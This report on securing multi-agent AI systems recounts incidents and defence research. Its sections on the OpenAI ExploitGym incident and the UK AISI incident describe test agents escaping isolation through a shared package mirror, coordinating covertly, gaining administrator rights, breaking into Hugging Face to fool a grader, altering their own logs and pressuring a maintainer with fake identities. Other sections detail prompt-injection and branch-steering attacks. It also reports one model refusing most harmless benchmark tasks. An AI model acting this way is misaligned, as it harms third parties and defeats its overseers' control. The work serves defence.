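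An inherited login can even let an attack reach another computer. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that a browser extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on any machine signed in to the same Claude account. The extension could also approve the permission prompts, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). An employee who signs in to a personal account at work could therefore expose the office computer to an extension in their home browser. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman, whose company sells protection against such extensions, argues that other Claude features share its design of letting a website direct an agent on the user's machine.

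### Harm outside the firm

Resetting the environment after a bad tool call on the web undoes only the changes on the operator's side. Cline withdrew the bad release the same morning, but users who had installed it had to find and remove OpenClaw themselves. People whose emails passed through postmark-mcp could change a leaked password, but they could not take back a leaked invoice or confidential memo.

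Many of those people had never chosen to use an AI agent, but had exchanged email with somebody who did. The joinery firm's clients and merchants are in the same position. The firm's contracts contain the merchants' prices, and its client records contain other people's addresses. If an attacker got the mail agent to send clients new bank details, the email would come from the firm's real account and pass any check on the sender. Clients who paid would lose the money, and the firm could do little except apologise and help them try to recover it.

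## When supposedly isolated agents share a network service

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had planted an instruction or a malicious tool. OpenAI had meant to run the agents without contact with each other or open internet access. The incident therefore tests two of the assumptions behind a local sandbox, that one run does not affect another and that nothing leaves the sandbox.

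### The intended isolation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must write a working exploit for it. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the most the models could do.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each test run had its own container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. Software outside the container controlled its network connections. Agents installed packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted on its internal network. Artifactory fetched packages from public registries and kept copies, so the containers didn't need to contact the registries directly. Some workloads could also get web content through a second intermediary, WebCache.

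OpenAI says it wanted these controls to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic and visits to prohibited destinations, and to see clearly which model did what on the network. The risks it lists all concern traffic between an agent and the outside world, not traffic between agents.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The first signs came on 8 May, when an agent in training had an ordinary spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database it couldn't reach, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over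 it. Their traffic crashed it on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy.

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. Within a day, some were back on the internet and had set up a new message board in the new copy of Artifactory. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed online. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. By then, the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and run code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle users' datasets.

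Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Some 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

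### A package store as a message board

Artifactory became a channel because it stored data that one run could change and another could see. Any service with that property can carry messages, whatever its purpose. The agents first left notes in files. After OpenAI rebuilt the service and restricted the requests agents could make, the agents put messages in folder names instead. Blocking one way of leaving messages does not close such a channel while the service still stores anything else that agents can influence.

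Zha and Wang's formula for memory poisoning also describes this case, except that the write and the read happened in runs that were supposed to be isolated from each other.

Only a small minority of the agents used the board, but one agent is enough to start a channel. If each agent independently had a one in 10,000 chance of leaving the first message, the chance that at least one agent in a batch of 20,000 would do so is about 86%. A team that tested a few hundred runs one at a time would probably never see the behaviour.

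The board turned separate runs into a multi-agent system that nobody had designed. One agent with a large remaining budget began coordinating the others, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the rest. The investigators think the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone.

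Training is part of the explanation. OpenAI trains its models to work with sub-agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes that this habit carried over to improvised channels. In rare cases, training then rewarded the use of those channels. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board was up. Replacing Artifactory erased the old messages, but not anything the model had learned from them. If a developer trains a model on its agents' runs, the model can carry what it learns from one run into later ones.

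### One login for many runs

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared an Artifactory login by design. Agents could therefore use access OpenAI had given them to write on the first message board, without exploiting anything. A shared login also makes it harder to attribute agents' network actions to particular runs, which OpenAI aims to do.

In late June, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights from this ordinary login. OpenAI then removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions. These changes closed that route, but the runs still shared the service, so the new message board appeared two days after the rebuild.

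The agents then used the board to share other people's credentials. The agent that found Hugging Face logins on 10 July posted 14 of them, so later runs could use them without searching. An orchestrator can inherit the combined rights of its sub-agents, and much the same happened here without one. Once agents can pass secrets to each other, each agent's access may grow to include whatever any of them has found.

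### One permitted path to the internet

On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt, and the agent then went through Artifactory.

A package mirror needs access to outside networks to fetch packages. If an agent can make the mirror request an address the agent chooses, the mirror connects using its own network permissions. This flaw is called server-side request forgery, and it makes the mirror a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A firewall around the agent's container can't prevent this, because the container only contacts the mirror, which it is allowed to use.

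A container that can reach a service with internet access may be able to reach the internet through that service, unless something checks each request the service makes. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from both direct internet access and this indirect, or transitive, access.

A related problem occurred in a separate workload on 26 May, when agents used WebCache and exposed logins to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI had provided WebCache for retrieving web content, but the agents used it to publish. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode is connected to the July break-in.

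### Alerts judged one at a time

OpenAI had several chances to notice the pattern:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to misuse Artifactory in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board and stepping stone | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
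| 5 July | After the crash, responders found that someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day |

Each of the first three responses makes some sense for the alert that prompted it, since security testers routinely scan networks and a crashed server needs repair. But by 5 July OpenAI had evidence that agents were communicating, reaching the internet and taking over the service that connected them, which were most of the elements of the July attack. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the message board at the time. The repair dealt with a vulnerability in Artifactory, but the behaviour that had found the vulnerability resumed two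 days later.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July.

Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

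### Adding the agents to the list of adversaries

The joinery firm's adversary was a timber merchant with a website. The system's own agents also belong on the list of adversaries because, as the Hugging Face incident showed, they can pursue their assigned task in ways that nobody authorised.

The instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that proved success. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed the grader would check how they had obtained the codes. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could try to fool it. The grader made no such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score without attacking anyone.

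Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined because they thought the research would be useful and because they tended to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board during the main period of the attack took part. Some also tried to alter the records of their own actions, so a threat model shouldn't assume that a log an agent can reach is accurate.

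Agents that may act this way belong in *S*, the set of untrusted sources in the system's graph, so a system can be exposed even if no stranger's text can enter it. Meta's Rule of Two does not cover this case, because an agent that reads no untrusted text can comply with the rule and still do this kind of damage.

Defences against prompt injection may still help with the agents that join in later. OpenAI names messages from other agents as one cause of the incident, and an agent that treats a peer's request as an instruction is making the same mistake that prompt injection exploits. But the first agent decided to look for a way around its task without being prompted by a hostile message, so a filter had nothing to catch.

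### How much the test conditions explain

OpenAI has good reasons to call the incident an outlier. The agents ran without the cyber filters, system prompts and automatic review of tool calls that OpenAI's products use. The research model was unusually persistent, and OpenAI gave some agents much larger reasoning budgets than customers can buy. Agents that worked longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

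Many of the tasks were also impossible, or close to it. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The benchmark's creators estimate that more of the tasks, 30% to 40%, are impossible.

OpenAI's strongest evidence comes from experiments it ran afterwards. Giving models the software and system prompt of its commercial products could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

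A 100-fold reduction is large, but it would still leave about seven of the roughly 700 agents in the attack. Seven agents might never have found each other or got very far, but a single agent found the Hugging Face logins, and a single agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The figures come from preliminary experiments by OpenAI, and the outside investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards.

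Companies often run agents without the full set of product safeguards. OpenAI says this is common in its own research, and customers who build agents directly on a model have to supply many of the protections themselves. Ordinary tasks can also be impossible to complete. The spreadsheet task in May became impossible by accident because its author had linked to files that the agent couldn't open.

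The same thing could easily happen at the joinery firm without anyone attacking it. Suppose a merchant moves its price list behind a customer login. The web agent reports that it can't see the prices, and the orchestrator, still trying to finish the comparison, asks the files agent whether the shared drive contains a password. The owner may be happy with this if the password is for the firm's own account, but less so if it belongs to a client who once lent it to a member of staff.

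### The UK institute's incident

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident in which agents didn't need to escape, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access for a cybersecurity challenge. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

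In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm, but says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being watchful.

Runs affected each other in this case too. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. UK AISI had run the agents in virtual machines isolated from its own systems, but when agents have internet access, any public site where they can post may serve as a shared store.

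Impossible tasks explain only part of this behaviour. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but in other runs it had everything it needed and still went beyond them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Models from other companies produced similar results, though Mythos 5 showed the problem most strongly.

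These results make it hard to rely on a model's own judgment of whether a target is real. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and introduced monitoring during runs. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, likewise warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends threat modelling of how agents could misuse their tools, permissions and network access.

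Isolation can also fail through a simple mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and a fourth, from January 2026, among transcripts the first search had missed. Trying to load a public website from inside the test environment before the first run would probably have revealed the connection.

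## Why securing each agent does not secure the system

If models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, developers can instead keep untrusted text away from any model that chooses actions. Researchers have built agents that work this way. The protection comes close to a guarantee for a single agent, but it fails when one protected agent writes to another in ordinary prose.

### Two models instead of one

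As Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), an assistant can split its work between two language models. A privileged model has the tools and sees only trusted text, mainly the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them sits a controller, ordinary software that runs the tools and stores their results under variable names. A request to summarise the latest email would go like this:

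1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and tells the model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

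An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but the privileged model, which has the tools, never reads it. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if software can check that answer, as it can with a choice from a fixed list of categories. Willison also warned against feeding one model's output into another, because the output may carry an injection. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is hard to build and one coding mistake can let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

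Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind later found a flaw in the pattern. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a correct plan, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

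### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL (2025), which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Before any tool runs, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The program can call the quarantined model as a function, for instance to extract an address from an email. A custom interpreter then runs the program, makes the tool calls and records which values each new value came from.

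According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), every value in CaMeL carries tags that record its sources and who may read it. CaMeL's term for these tags is "capabilities", but they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities were tokens that granted access. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. In Bob's case, the tags show that the address came from the notes. The policy can then refuse to send the document or ask the user, but somebody has to write and maintain such policies.

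The program provides control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define in terms of a control-flow plan, a program fixed in advance that determines which tools run and in what order, based on what the tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it cannot depart from a plan derived from the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may decide which planned branch runs, but cannot add a new one. The policies protect the data that flows through the plan, such as Bob's address.

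### A leak through three protected agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send emails and post messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each agent ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 as both the privileged and the quarantined model. The researchers set no data policies, so the experiment tested only control flow. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarising all job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

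1. The orchestrator's privileged model wrote a program with three steps: get the records from the database agent, have the quarantined model summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent wrote a program that ran one query and returned the result. Its privileged model never saw the records.
3. The orchestrator's interpreter stored the records in a variable, and the quarantined model summarised them, planted instruction included.
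4. The interpreter inserted the summary into the sentence that asked the notification agent to message Julie.
5. The notification agent's privileged model received that whole sentence as its user's request. It wrote a program that sent the Slack message and then emailed the data to the attacker.

The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs whether or not the instruction was in the database. The notification agent also followed its plan exactly, but it had made that plan from text written by a stranger. CaMeL trusts its user by design, and here the user was another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues coined the term "boundary laundering" for this failure.

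Using CaMeL in each agent does stop attacks that depend on taking over the agent that reads the planted text. The OMNI-LEAK attack, which needs the database agent to run an extra query on a private table, failed in all five trials. Five trials are few, but the design explains the result, because planted text cannot add a query to a program the agent has already written.

### The proof and how far it reaches

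Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that any hierarchical system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has that property. The proof relies on an expressivity assumption, namely that agents can do two ordinary things. First, for any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call it and return the result. Second, for any pair of tools, some request makes the agent call one and use its result in a call to the other. Sub-agents count as tools, and the pair may be the same tool twice.

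If an agent with an untrusted tool also has a sub-agent, there is a request that makes it call the tool and write the result into the sub-agent's instructions. The sub-agent bases its plan on those instructions, so its plan depends on untrusted data.

If the agent has a parent, some request makes the parent ask the agent for the tool's output and then call the agent again with instructions that contain that output. The untrusted data that the agent fetched then comes back to it as a command. Every agent in a system of two or more has a parent or a sub-agent, so the argument covers every agent. In a deeper tree, the proof as written also assumes that the human's request can reach the right agent in the right form, which is true if agents can relay requests word for word.

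The joinery firm's web agent takes its tasks from an orchestrator. If the owner asks the system to read a merchant's page and look up the products it recommends, the orchestrator may send text from the page back to the web agent as a search instruction. This would let the merchant write the web agent's next task without involving the files or mail agents.

The expressivity assumption is reasonable for agents that exchange free text, but a designer can build a system where it doesn't hold. If the orchestrator can only choose from prewritten messages, a web page can influence which message the orchestrator sends but not its wording.

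The claim also shows only that some request breaks integrity, not that most do or that an attacker gains anything when one does. A plan can depend on a web page harmlessly, for example when a sub-agent's instructions include a correct price from the page. The claim applies to untrusted data in general, not just data from the web. In the experiment, the planted instruction was in a database, but it could equally have been in a customer's email. Adding a web tool immediately satisfies the condition about untrusted data and lets anyone with a website supply that data.

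### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a message and a set of variables. The sub-agent's privileged model reads the message as an instruction. It cannot read the variables, which are named values, but its program can fetch them while running and pass them to a tool or to the quarantined model.

The interpreter refuses any call whose message depends on a tool's output. It keeps each value's tags when the value passes between agents, so data policies can apply across the whole system.

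Each sub-agent therefore plans only from trusted text. An analyst can replace every call in the orchestrator's plan with the plan of the sub-agent it calls, and repeat this down the tree. The result is a single plan for the whole system that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

In the joinery firm, the mail agent would be told to send the bookkeeper the text in a variable called "summary". If a merchant's note about a price-matching scheme got into that text, the bookkeeper would find an odd paragraph in the email, but the mail agent would have no reason to act on the note.

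### Attack rates and lost work

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker's goals in simulated office, banking, chat and travel applications. They divided the tools among two to four sub-agents and added an orchestrator. Each model faced 949 attacks in each configuration. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, from separate runs without attacks, the share of tasks completed:

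| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, CaMeL in each agent | Attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
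| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all of them cases of boundary laundering. Protecting each agent separately removed nearly all the risk the benchmark measures. But the benchmark was designed for single agents and its attacks did not adapt to the defence, so 0.2% probably understates what an attacker could achieve by targeting the boundary between agents.

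GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, so multi-CaMeL did not measurably improve its security. It also reduced the share of tasks the model completed by about 20 percentage points. The argument for using multi-CaMeL with such a model therefore depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. In Gray Swan's competition, adaptive attackers succeeded against every model they targeted.

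The researchers also measured the loss of useful work on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They excluded 29 tasks that could not be completed as written, leaving 112. CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points with CaMeL in each agent and a further 0.85 with multi-CaMeL.

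Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional performance loss from multi-CaMeL modest, which is fair for a firm that already uses CaMeL. For a firm that doesn't, the relevant figure is the total loss, which was 8 points for GPT-5.5 and 20.5 for Fable 5. Fable 5's low scores on MultiAgentDojo have a separate cause. It refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Of the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

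Most of the failures happened because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a merchant's page has a notice that the price list has moved, an ordinary web agent follows the link, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. Sub-agents also sometimes returned data for the wrong machine or dates, and the parent's program continued anyway.

Completion rates may also overstate how well the system works. In one run that the paper presents as a success for multi-CaMeL, the user wanted to send two people feedback about their websites. The orchestrator wrote the feedback into its program before any agent had opened either site, and praised one for its "clean design". The planted instruction had no effect, but the orchestrator had invented the feedback. In the same run, the system took an email address from one of the pages and invited its owner to the company's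 Slack. Without a data policy, an attacker who changed that address could have chosen whom the system invited.

### Steering a plan without changing it

Multi-CaMeL still lets untrusted data determine which planned branch runs. Suppose the joinery firm's owner asks the system to order a sample from any merchant cheaper than the current supplier. A merchant can get the order by posting a false low price, even though the system follows its plan exactly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) named this attack "branch steering".

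CaMeL-NOVA adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear there. Its plans contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo, and an attacker might exploit any of the extra branches. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and landed on the attacker's site.

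In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) ran 74 attacks against both CaMeL-NOVA and an ordinary agent. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA and 90.5% against the ordinary agent, so control-flow integrity alone made almost no difference. CaMeL-NOVA has no data policies, because the same click can open a preview or confirm a payment. Their own system, COBRA, sets limits for each branch in advance, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. Software then checks every outgoing request against those limits. COBRA stopped every attack in the benchmark and kept 97% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. However, the same researchers designed the benchmark, and COBRA does not check whether the observation behind a branch is true, so a seller could still win an order by listing a false price.

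Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter can also miss a dependency. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and change it only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program leaves the variable unchanged, so the interpreter never marks it as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is not low. The program can then use the variable to decide whether to email an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. Their argument for the protocol still holds, but the current software may let some untrusted data influence a message. Garby and colleagues also showed that CaMeL can leak a secret bit by bit as it retries failed programs, a problem multi-CaMeL avoids because it does not retry.

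The guarantee covers only trees, in which each sub-agent has one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues think they could extend it to sub-agents with several parents if each new parent starts a fresh conversation. Agents that share a notes file or talk as equals are harder to cover, because there may be no clear call where instructions can be separated from data.

These designs also need some parts of the system to be trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists the user, the planning model and the tools' own code. The designs therefore don't protect against a malicious email tool like postmark-mcp, or against agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, which misbehaved without any hostile text prompting them.

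### Labels on every piece of data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older security method that labels data at its source and carries the labels along to everything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system called FIDES that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label *i* is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label *R* is the set of people who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the labels combine too:

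(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂), where T ⊔ U = U

Suppose the joinery firm trusts its contracts and lets only the owner and the bookkeeper read them. A merchant's price page is untrusted, and anyone may read it. A summary of both is untrusted, and only those two people may read it. FIDES can require that only trusted data determine whether to send an email and to whom, while allowing untrusted text in the body. It can also require that every recipient be allowed to read the contents. The summary can then go to the bookkeeper but not to a merchant.

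If the planning model read the price page itself, its whole conversation would become untrusted and it could no longer send the email. FIDES therefore hides such data in variables. Unlike CaMeL, it plans one step at a time and can let the planner learn limited information from hidden data. For example, a quarantined model might answer a question about a page with only yes or no, which is too little information to carry an instruction.

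Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After correcting the benchmark's scoring errors, they counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent and none against FIDES. The basic agent also stopped every attack once they gave it label-based policies, but its completion rate on the chat tasks fell from 93% to 20%. FIDES completed 48%, so its main advantage is completing more tasks under the same kind of protection.

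FIDES controls direct copying but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Noninterference is a stronger property that covers both. In Garby and colleagues' version, changing an input that an observer isn't allowed to learn about cannot change the probabilities of what that observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The same rule can stop untrusted inputs from influencing trusted results. They proved noninterference for a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that covers the interpreter. Multi-CaMeL does not have this property, because untrusted data can influence which branches it takes.

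Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 harmless runs, while CaMeL completed 32 without its policies and 18 with them. Part of this is due to endorsement, which lets Randori's planner declare in advance that certain untrusted data is acceptable for a certain use.

Both successful attacks exploited an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with another payment request. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack but also can't do the task. Labels cannot resolve this, because the user has told the agent to do what an untrusted document says.

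In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never include, so planning in advance was generally enough to stop the attack. This probably also explains part of CaMeL's success on MultiAgentDojo, which includes the same banking tasks.

Labels tend to spread until they block ordinary work, a problem called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how this depends on the arrangement of agents, without running any language models. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the share of calls affected by a sensitive label was about five percentage points higher with a central orchestrator than in an ideal layout. This was the worst result among the four standard layouts, because data from every agent passed through the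 orchestrator and left its label there. Direct links between all the agents avoided the increase, but *n* agents then have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links to monitor. Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the overall spread, though no layout prevented it. The simulation assumes that an orchestrator takes on the label of everything it passes along, so labels should spread less if the orchestrator keeps data in variables it can't read.

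Better evidence about a source could also make some labels less restrictive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that documentation with a verified signature might justify a narrower label than an anonymous web page.

### Checking the calls between agents

Other defences leave the messages between agents in ordinary prose and have a model check whether each one fits the user's task. Jha and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can evade such checks. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the checker may fail because its criteria for relevance to the task are brittle or because it sees too little of the run to judge. For example, a merchant's demand that the firm confirm its contract looks relevant to a price comparison.

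*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes ControlValve, Jha and colleagues' alternative. During planning, when all the information is still trusted, a language model draws up a graph of permitted calls and writes a rule for each one. While the agents work, ordinary software checks every call against the graph, and a language model then judges whether the call obeys its rule. ControlValve does not cover influence through shared memory, because a planted note can reach an agent without any unusual call.

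For the joinery firm's price comparison, the graph would let the orchestrator call the web agent, the files agent and the mail agent. A merchant who wants to steal the contracts needs the same three calls in the same order, so the graph would not stop the theft. A rule that the mail agent may write only to the bookkeeper would stop it, if the planning model included the rule and the judging model applied it correctly. Ordinary software can compare an email address with a permitted one more reliably than a language model can.

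## Permissions, network limits and approval outside the model

A rule that the mail agent may send messages only to the bookkeeper still works when the merchant has misled every model in the system. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends planning for that case, and compares an agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company also uses software to cap refunds. The controls below mostly restrict what a misled agent can do.

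| Control | Where it sits | What it checks | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights scoped to the subtask | In the software that runs tool calls | Whether this agent holds a right to this call | Use of a right that only another agent needs | Misuse of a right the agent does need |
| Short-lived credentials for each agent | At the service the agent logs in to | Whether the login fits this agent and job, and is still valid | Later reuse of a stolen login | Anything an agent does while the login is valid |
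| Destination allow-list | At the network gateway or in the browser | The address of each outgoing request | Traffic to other sites | Hostile text on approved sites, and data sent to them |
| Separate browser profile | In the browser | Nothing; it withholds the user's logins | Actions in accounts the user has open elsewhere | Accounts the user opens inside the profile |
| Signed messages with provenance | Between agents | Who sent a message and what went into it | Forged or altered messages | Hostile text that an honest agent signs |
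| Human approval | Before a consequential action | Whatever the prompt shows | Actions the person recognises as wrong | Actions that look ordinary |

### Rights for one subtask

Least privilege is the long-established rule that a program should have only the rights its job requires. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies it to each sub-agent separately in CapScope, a system for coding agents. Before any agent opens a file, a language model predicts which rights the job will need, seeing only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary software turns this prediction into a fixed limit. When the orchestrator delegates a subtask, it also proposes rights for the sub-agent, and the software grants only those within the limit.

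A right is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a kind of effect (reading, writing or running a command) and *φ* is a test of the call's inputs, such as whether a file is in a certain folder. Agent *i* holds a set of rights Σᵢ. If it proposes a call with effect *e* and inputs *a*, the software runs the call only when Σᵢ contains some (*e*, *φ*) for which *φ*(*a*) is true. This check doesn't depend on the text that led the model to propose the call.

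In the tests, an orchestrator had one sub-agent run a failing test suite, another edit the code and a third run the tests again. Planted text asked for an extra command or file change that would have looked normal in another job. The researchers ran four versions 75 times each:

| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
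| A fixed list of forbidden actions for all agents | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| Separate rights for each agent (CapScope) | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

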